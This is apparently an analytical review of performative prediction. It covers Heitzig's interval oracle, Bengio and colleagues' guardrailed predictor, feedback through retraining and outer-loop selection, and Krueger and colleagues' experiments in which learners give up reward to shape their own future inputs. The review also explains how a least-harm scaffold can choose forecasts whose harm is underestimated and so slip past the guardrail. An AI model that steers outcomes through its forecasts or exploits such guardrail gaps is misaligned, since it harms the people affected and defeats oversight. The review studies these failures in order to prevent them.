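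For the loan, the baseline is 0.10 and repeated forecasting settles at 0.25, so the oracle reports 0.10 to 0.25. For the bank with nervous depositors, the range depends on a baseline that the response function does not supply. If 40 per cent of such banks fail when no forecast appears, repeated forecasting gives 0.40, 0.367, 0.324, 0.273 and so on down to 0.059, so the oracle reports 0.059 to 0.40.

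This leaves out 0.500 and 0.941, although either would come true if published alone. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that a reader who honestly starts from the baseline will never reach them. An alternative rule, which Heitzig calls even-handed, reports the smallest set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the bank, this set is the interval from 0.059 to 0.941.

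Limited precision harms intervals less than single forecasts. The oracle rounds the endpoints outwards, so with two decimal places it would report 0.05 to 0.40. The interval becomes slightly wider, but rounding can't leave the oracle without an answer.

### What the set costs

The loan example shows the drawback most clearly. It has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.25, so there is no need to choose among forecasts, yet the oracle replaces that number with an interval 15 points wide. Having a unique self-consistent forecast is therefore not enough to shrink the oracle's set to a single number. Heitzig proves that the set does shrink to a single number when the event doesn't respond to the forecast at all.

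For the bank, the cost also appears in the number of failures. Suppose depositors respond to an interval as they would to its midpoint.

| What the oracle publishes | Failures among 1,000 banks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 |
| 0.059, chosen because it minimises failures | 59 |
| 0.059 to 0.40, the smallest interval | 170 |
| 0.059 to 0.941, the even-handed interval | 500 |

Publishing the smallest interval leads to fewer failures than publishing nothing, but nearly three times as many as the chosen forecast. The even-handed interval leads to more failures than publishing nothing, because its midpoint alarms depositors more than having no forecast does. Each interval contains the failure rate that results from publishing it, as the theory guarantees, but a depositor learns almost nothing from "between 6 and 94 per cent". Different assumptions about how people read intervals would give different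 failure rates.

The rule also makes the answer sensitive to the baseline. If 49 per cent of banks fail without a forecast, the oracle reports 0.059 to 0.49, and under the midpoint assumption 22 per cent then fail. If the baseline is 51 per cent, it reports 0.51 to 0.941, and 78 per cent fail. A predictor that misjudged the baseline by two points could move the failure rate by 56 points without making any choice. In the proposal's favour, old records are most informative about the baseline, because they often come from years when nobody published a forecast, but they contain no evidence of how people respond to a published interval. Heitzig lists how to estimate responses to reports that nobody makes as an open question.

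Designers must still decide whether to allow scattered sets or only intervals, and whether to use the smallest set or the even-handed one. They make these decisions once, before seeing any question, so a predictor can't use them to favour an outcome. The same is true of a scaffold that always picks the forecast with the least predicted harm, but Heitzig's rule, unlike the scaffold, never refers to what happens in the world. That is a strong reason to prefer it for an election forecast, but for a bank run it means discarding the information that would save the banks.

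Heitzig offers the rule as one criterion that an audited scaffold could adopt, and acknowledges that such a scaffold releases a single output. A lender likewise has to charge one interest rate, so an interval from the oracle leaves the choice to the lender. Intervals suit the guardrail better, because it only has to decide whether to release a prediction. It can release the prediction if the whole interval for harm is below the limit, and refer the case to a person if the interval straddles the limit.

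### Which release the safety theorem covers

Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, and what counts as dangerous depends on what the scaffold releases. The paper defines this released value, q, differently in two places. In Definition 5.9, which measures how much a release raises the odds of harm, q is the scaffold's exact or approximate solution to the consistency constraint. In Definition 5.11, which specifies the predictor with its guardrail, q = Q(y | x), the raw answer to the question as asked. The definition of a dangerous predictor uses the guardrailed predictor, and an earlier remark confirms that the theorem applies to this policy. Read literally, then, the theorem covers a scaffold that either releases the raw answer or withholds it.

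The two policies can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose the predictor's prior treats every published forecast for the bank as equally likely. Its raw answer to "will the bank fail?" is then the average of f, which is 0.50. Publishing 0.50 raises the risk from the baseline of 0.40, an increase of about 0.41 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). A guardrail with a limit of 0.3 would withhold the forecast, and 400 banks in 1,000 would fail, while one with a limit of 0.5 would release it, and 500 would fail. A scaffold that solved the constraint and chose the least harmful solution would publish 0.059 under either limit.

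Definition 5.11 may contain a slip, since the scaffold chooses among self-consistent values in the rest of the paper. The proof would still hold after a correction, because it works for any definition of "dangerous" for which C_bad exists. But changing the released value changes which predictors count as dangerous, which changes both R_shell (how common they are before training) and C_bad (how much training multiplies their share). Bengio and colleagues would then need a new informal argument that both are small.

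A scaffold that picks the candidate with the lowest estimated harm tends to pick one whose harm the predictor has underestimated. Suppose three self-consistent forecasts carry true risks of harm of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.30, and the predictor gets the first two right but estimates the third at 0.005. The scaffold selects the third, and the guardrail lets it through because it relies on the same estimate. A policy that released only the raw answer might never have evaluated that forecast. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Selecting for low estimates reduces the coordination required, so their argument is harder to make for this kind of scaffold.

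## Does retraining on later data bring the feedback back?

A dataset that is fixed for one training run can still contain the effects of an earlier predictor. Suppose the lender trains a predictor on years in which it published nothing, then publishes the predictor's answer, 0.10. Of the next 1,000 borrowers, 160 default. The lender adds their files to its archive, closes the archive again and trains a second predictor on it. The second predictor can't have caused anything in this dataset, so the dataset meets the same condition as the first dataset. But 60 of the 160 defaults happened because the first predictor's published answer affected borrowers.

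Bengio and colleagues allow retraining on later data, but their safety theorem covers only a single run. Whether feedback returns therefore depends on what carries over from one run to the next. This includes records, which may or may not note what the lender had published, and the developers' decisions about which kind of predictor to build again.

### Records that state what the lender published

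If each file states the published number, the second dataset is more useful than the first because it also shows how borrowers respond to a published number. Borrowers who saw no number defaulted at a rate of 0.10, and those who saw 0.10 defaulted at 0.16. If the effect is proportional to the number, the predictor can estimate that publishing 0.25 would lead to a default rate of 0.25, even though no one has published that number yet.

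But the two groups borrowed in different years, so a recession in between would look like an effect of publication. The lender can prevent this by continuing to publish nothing for a randomly chosen group of borrowers, who would live through the same recession.

The label also helps only if the question specifies what the lender will publish this time. Otherwise, the second predictor has to infer it. Its data now include records of the lender publishing 0.10, and the design requires future variables to share their mechanisms with past ones, so it may reasonably infer 0.10 again and answer 0.16. If the lender publishes that raw answer, a third predictor may infer 0.16 and answer 0.196. Retraining without labels produces the same sequence.

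That argument is an inference from the definitions in the fixed-data design, but it affects one of the design's main assumptions. Before the first release, the designers can choose a neutral prior over what the lender will publish, but by the second run, evidence from the records has changed it.

A log of releases also contains a very similar predictor's answers to thousands of questions, so a new predictor trained on it can more easily anticipate its own output. This gives developers a reason to state the release in every question where they can, and to set the expected release by hand where they can't.

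### Records that leave it out

Without labels, the second predictor learns only that 16 per cent of recent borrowers defaulted. Training on each new year's records then moves the published number towards 0.25, as the retraining theorem predicts. Many lenders would instead train on all their records. The table assumes equal numbers of borrowers each year.

| Training run | Published number, latest year's records only | Published number, all records so far |
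|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.196 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.231 | 0.164 |
| 10 | 0.248 | 0.184 |

Keeping the old records slows the loop without changing where it ends. After 100 runs the published number would be about 0.22 and still rising. Meanwhile the predictor is wrong for everyone. The tenth run predicts 0.184, but borrowers default at a rate of 0.10 when their number stays private and 0.21 when they see it.

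When several predictions are self-consistent, unlabelled retraining can also make the effect of a random error permanent. Suppose the first predictor in the random-walk example happens, by random error, to publish the forecasts that steer the point to +10. Those forecasts come true, so a second predictor trained on the resulting records learns and publishes the same numbers, which come true again. The system keeps steering the point towards +10, although no training run rewarded it for doing so.

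Consequence-invariance doesn't rule out feedback through retraining. The condition compares possible futures while holding the past fixed, and by the second run the first predictor's steering is part of the past.

Adding the published forecasts to these records might not be enough to separate their effect from a natural drift towards +10, because the forecast depended entirely on the point's position. As with the salaried and self-employed borrowers, someone would have to vary the forecast at a given position to tell the two apart.

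### Keeping the models whose deployments went well

Feedback can also return through the developers' choices, even if no deployment records enter the training data. Suppose that each year the lender tries two versions of its training recipe at different branches. One leads to reported risks a percentage point lower than under the current recipe, and the other to risks a point higher. The lower reported risks lead to fewer defaults and a smaller live error, so the lender keeps the recipe that produced them and repeats the comparison the following year.

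If each version trains on the previous year's records, a published number that starts at 0.25 falls to 0.24, then 0.224, and reaches 0 in the twelfth year. Real comparisons are noisy, but with 10,000 borrowers at each branch, the lender would pick the lower-reporting version in the first year about 97 per cent of the time. The lender would end up with a predictor that understates risk without anyone intending it, because each year's choice looks like ordinary quality control.

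Checking predictions against closed records would reveal this drift, because after five years the chosen recipe's predictions are five points lower than its own training data imply. The check would miss a recipe whose predictions differ only on live questions.

Requirement 3.36 of the fixed-data design bans selecting predictors for their consequences, but it applies within a training process, so it arguably doesn't cover a manager who decides in January which recipe to fund. The paper's introduction is broader and excludes any loop in which deployment outcomes shape the selection of future predictors. A lender would have to follow the broader wording, because the safety theorem starts from the share of dangerous predictors before training. Choosing recipes by their results could raise that share from one generation to the next even if every training run obeyed the rules.

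Following the broader wording strictly would be awkward, because a hospital that finds its predictor has harmed patients should stop using it, and withdrawing it is a selection based on consequences. If hospitals withdraw only the predictors whose harm they notice, the predictors still in use will include those whose harm is hard to notice. One way to limit this is to respond to an incident by changing the guardrail or the definition of harm, both of which the design allows to depend on consequences, and to judge the predictor itself only on closed records.

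Recommender systems choose what to show people online, and their recommendations influence users. Choosing which recommender to deploy therefore also means choosing how users will change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating those changes before deployment, using a model of users built from past interactions, and comparing them with changes considered safe, such as those that would happen without the system's interference. This would replace some live trials with predictions, but the predictions depend on whether past interactions reveal how a new recommender would affect users.

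### Experiments with an outer loop

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether selection of this kind can change what a learner does. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. When a learner could perform better by causing such a shift but never learns to do so, they call the incentive hidden. They ran experiments to find changes to the training procedure that would reveal it.

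In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so predicting zero for both gives the smallest immediate error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance in the next round. Predicting slightly above 0.5 makes the next round easier but adds about 0.25 to the current squared error. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts this added error.

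The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a full point in the next. A learner that always cooperates therefore averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The experimenters set the learner to maximize only the current reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it shows the learner giving up current reward to improve its future circumstances.

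Ordinary learners almost always passed both tests. The experimenters then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically overwrites the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. They kept the same measure of performance, but learners in large populations often failed. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent copying.

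The learners failed even when copying happened after every round, so that the outer loop compared them on only one round's reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happens because a learner that is cooperating now probably cooperated in the previous round too, which raises its current reward. In an example with five cooperating learners, one switches to defection and receives a reward of 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, the worst in the group, so the outer loop overwrites it.

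This result matters for a lender that assumes it is safe to compare versions on the current month's accuracy alone. If last year's low published numbers improved the finances of one branch's borrowers, those borrowers are easier to predict this month, and the version that influenced them scores better in the comparison.

Cooperation sometimes emerged without an outer loop. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, settled into mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, although it too optimized only for immediate reward. This happened only when the experimenters gave it a particular starting history; otherwise it always learned to defect.

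As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through several copies of the environment. When a learner sacrificed reward to improve its environment, the next learner there got the benefit. This "context swapping" reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, and no Q-learning run mostly cooperated. The main exception was a population of ten with copying after every round, where cooperation still reached 20 per cent.

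The experimenters also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated the site. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and it caused less shift below that level. Less accurate recommenders may not have been able to exploit changes in their users.

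Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news site because the copies of the site diverged, and a recommender moved to another copy had not learned to predict the users there. A lender that rotated its models between branches could have the same trouble, because each branch's borrowers would have adapted to different published numbers.

These experiments are simulations, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the influence on users into the environment. The results show that selection can strengthen such an influence when it exists. The experiments used small learners that keep acting in a live environment, so they don't test a single run on closed records, where Krueger and colleagues consider such incentives absent. They also copied weights directly from one learner to another, which is a much tighter form of selection than a company's yearly choice between recipes.

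Evan Hubinger has written code that replicates parts of the prisoner's-dilemma experiment. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI ADS*, by one of the original experimenters, proposes giving the same test to large language models. It argues that pretraining on text should produce a model that ignores the consequences of its outputs, but that it could fail to do so. However, the test was designed for learning algorithms, which receive the reward during training, whereas someone would have to explain the goal to a finished language model. The model might then cooperate because it is imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. The discussion suggests using material very unlike that text, such as an invented language, to make imitation a less likely explanation.

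### Training on text that earlier models wrote

A version of the unlabelled loop occurs with language models, because people publish model-written text and developers collect it for later training. Shumailov and colleagues gave the best-known warning about this in 2024, after studying models trained repeatedly on generated text. According to Hardt's summary of this line of work, such training can make a model lose parts of the original distribution or degenerate in other ways.

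Rare expressions can disappear by chance when each model trains on the previous model's output. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 human sentences, one of which contains a rare idiom, and learns every frequency exactly. It then writes 1,000 sentences to train the next model. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the idiom, in which case no later model can recover it. After ten generations, the chance that the idiom has disappeared is about 84 per cent. If every training set also includes the original 1,000 sentences, the idiom can't disappear.

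Hardt cites later studies, including one by Gerstgrasser and colleagues from the same year, which found that fresh or accumulated human data can stabilise the loop. Hardt's own result, described earlier, is a proof about idealised training.

Keeping the original human text in the training data can stop models from getting worse without correcting an error that earlier models have already added to that data. Suppose the first model differs from human text in some respect, and each later model trains on the original human text plus an equal batch from every earlier model. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, half of the first model's error remains in every later generation. If developers also add an equal batch of new human text each time, the error falls to 33 per cent of the first model's, then 27 per cent, then 23 per cent, and keeps shrinking.

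New human text helps less if its writers have been reading the models' output. Suppose people would use some phrase in 10 per cent of documents without influence from models, and each ten-point rise in the models' use of it raises people's use by two points. Repeated retraining on any constant mixture of human and model text then brings the phrase to 12.5 per cent of documents. A larger share of human text only makes it reach that level sooner. The feedback works as in the loan example but is weaker, with human text in place of the borrowers.

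Some of the text will be about AI systems, so a model could also learn how to behave from descriptions of how models behave. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that a model trained to imitate what people write also comes to imitate human drives. Stories and news reports about AI systems could influence a model in a similar way. For example, if the claim that predictive systems favour self-fulfilling forecasts is widely repeated, models trained on that text could become more likely to favour them.

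Their design would treat such a passage as a communication act to explain rather than imitate, but whether this works is an open empirical question. A direct test would train two models on archives that differ only in their content about AI systems, then compare the models' answers to questions where the answer affects the outcome. If the archives also differed in other ways, the comparison could not isolate the cause.

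### Clinical, credit and policing systems

In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) use two hospital models as running examples. One predicts which patients are likely to die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to replace life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted. The other predicts which discharged patients will soon return to hospital. A high predicted risk can prompt follow-up care that keeps them at home. The examples illustrate how feedback arises, but not how often.

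The mortality model can become more accurate as it does more harm. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients are frail, and all 1,000 are treated. Of these, 60 per cent of the frail patients and 20 per cent of the others die. A model trained on these records predicts a risk of death of 0.60 for frail patients and 0.20 for the others. Doctors then withdraw treatment from everyone with a predicted risk above 0.50, and 90 per cent of the frail patients die.

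| | Doctors treat everyone | Doctors act on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 1,000 patients | 400 | 550 |
| Chance that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives (ties count half) | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Expected squared error after training on the resulting records | 0.20 | 0.125 |

The retrained model predicts 0.90 for frail patients and is perfectly calibrated, even though an extra 150 people have died. A hospital that evaluated the model only against outcomes would conclude that it had improved. The figures are invented, so they show that this can happen but not that it has. A record that doctors had withdrawn treatment because of the prediction would expose the problem by distinguishing the later deaths from the earlier ones.

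The readmission model can fail in the opposite way. Suppose a high-risk patient returns with probability 0.40 without follow-up and 0.15 with it, and the hospital provides follow-up above a predicted risk of 0.30. The first model predicts 0.40, so patients receive follow-up and only 15 per cent return. A model retrained on those records predicts 0.15, the hospital stops the follow-up, and the rate goes back to 40 per cent. Each retraining reverses the previous decision, but if the records included who received follow-up, the model could predict both rates and the decisions would stop alternating.

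Fybish and Susnjak describe lenders whose later data contain only the loans they approved. Suppose a lender rejects a group of applicants because its model predicts a default rate of 0.35, and the group's true rate then falls to 0.15. The lender makes no loans to the group, so it never finds out. Logging the prediction doesn't help without an outcome to compare it with. If the lender approved 100 of these applicants at random, about 15 would default instead of the predicted 35, making the error obvious.

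Predictive policing has a similar problem when police records depend on where officers go. Two districts with equal crime might happen to have 11 and 10 recorded offences. If a model sends every patrol to the district with more records, and only patrols record offences, all new records come from that district. Fybish and Susnjak, drawing on a classification by Pagan and colleagues, call this a sampling feedback loop and note that it can eventually remove a population from the data. Dividing each district's recorded offences by its number of patrols would reveal the mistake, but only if some patrols still visited the other district.

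Evidence from recommender systems in use is more direct, but it concerns a different question. Krueger and colleagues cite Flaxman and Goel's study of 50,000 internet users in the United States, which found that use of social media and search engines was correlated with both more exposure to opposing views and a greater average ideological distance between users. They also cite Facebook's own research, which found that its news-feed algorithm affected the uniformity of the posts people saw almost as much as their choice of friends did. Neither finding shows that a later model learned from changes that an earlier one had caused, because the first is a correlation and the second concerns what the system displayed.

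### What a release log should contain

The evidence is strongest for retraining on unlabelled records, where theorems and simulations show that an earlier model's effects can carry over into a later one. For selection by results, the evidence is the simulations by Krueger and colleagues. The case that labelled records are safe depends mainly on the definitions in the fixed-data design, with some support from the census simulations described earlier. None of this evidence measures how strong the feedback is in a particular bank or hospital.

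An institution could measure this feedback if it logged every release. For each case, the log would need the question and its context, the version of the predictor, the raw answer, the number published (or a note that none was), and the time. It would also need who saw the number, what they did because of it, and what happened afterwards. The raw answer and the published number need separate entries because the scaffold may change or withhold the answer. The log needs the action because a published risk of 0.25 may affect a borrower only through the interest rate.

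The lender would also publish no forecast for one randomly chosen group and slightly varied forecasts for another. Where regulation forbids random prices, the lender could charge everyone by the same rule and vary only whether borrowers see the forecast. This would miss any effect that works through the price.

With such a log, the lender could train two predictors on the same files, one with the release information and one without it. Suppose the files come from a year in which most borrowers saw a prediction of 0.10. If feedback has returned, the predictor without the release information will predict nearly 0.16 for a new borrower who will see nothing, although such borrowers default at a rate of 0.10. The other predictor should predict 0.10 if its input specifies that the lender will publish nothing, and 0.16 if it specifies that the lender will publish 0.10. With 1,000 borrowers in each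 group, the six-percentage-point difference is about four times its standard error, so one year's lending would be enough to detect it.

To detect selection, the lender must keep the versions it rejected and its reasons for rejecting them. It could then score every version twice, once on closed records and once on live cases. If the kept versions tend to beat the rejected ones on live cases but not on closed records, their advantage may come from their effect on borrowers. Running a kept version and a rejected one on the same borrowers, without publishing either forecast, would show whether the advantage disappears when borrowers can't respond to the forecasts.
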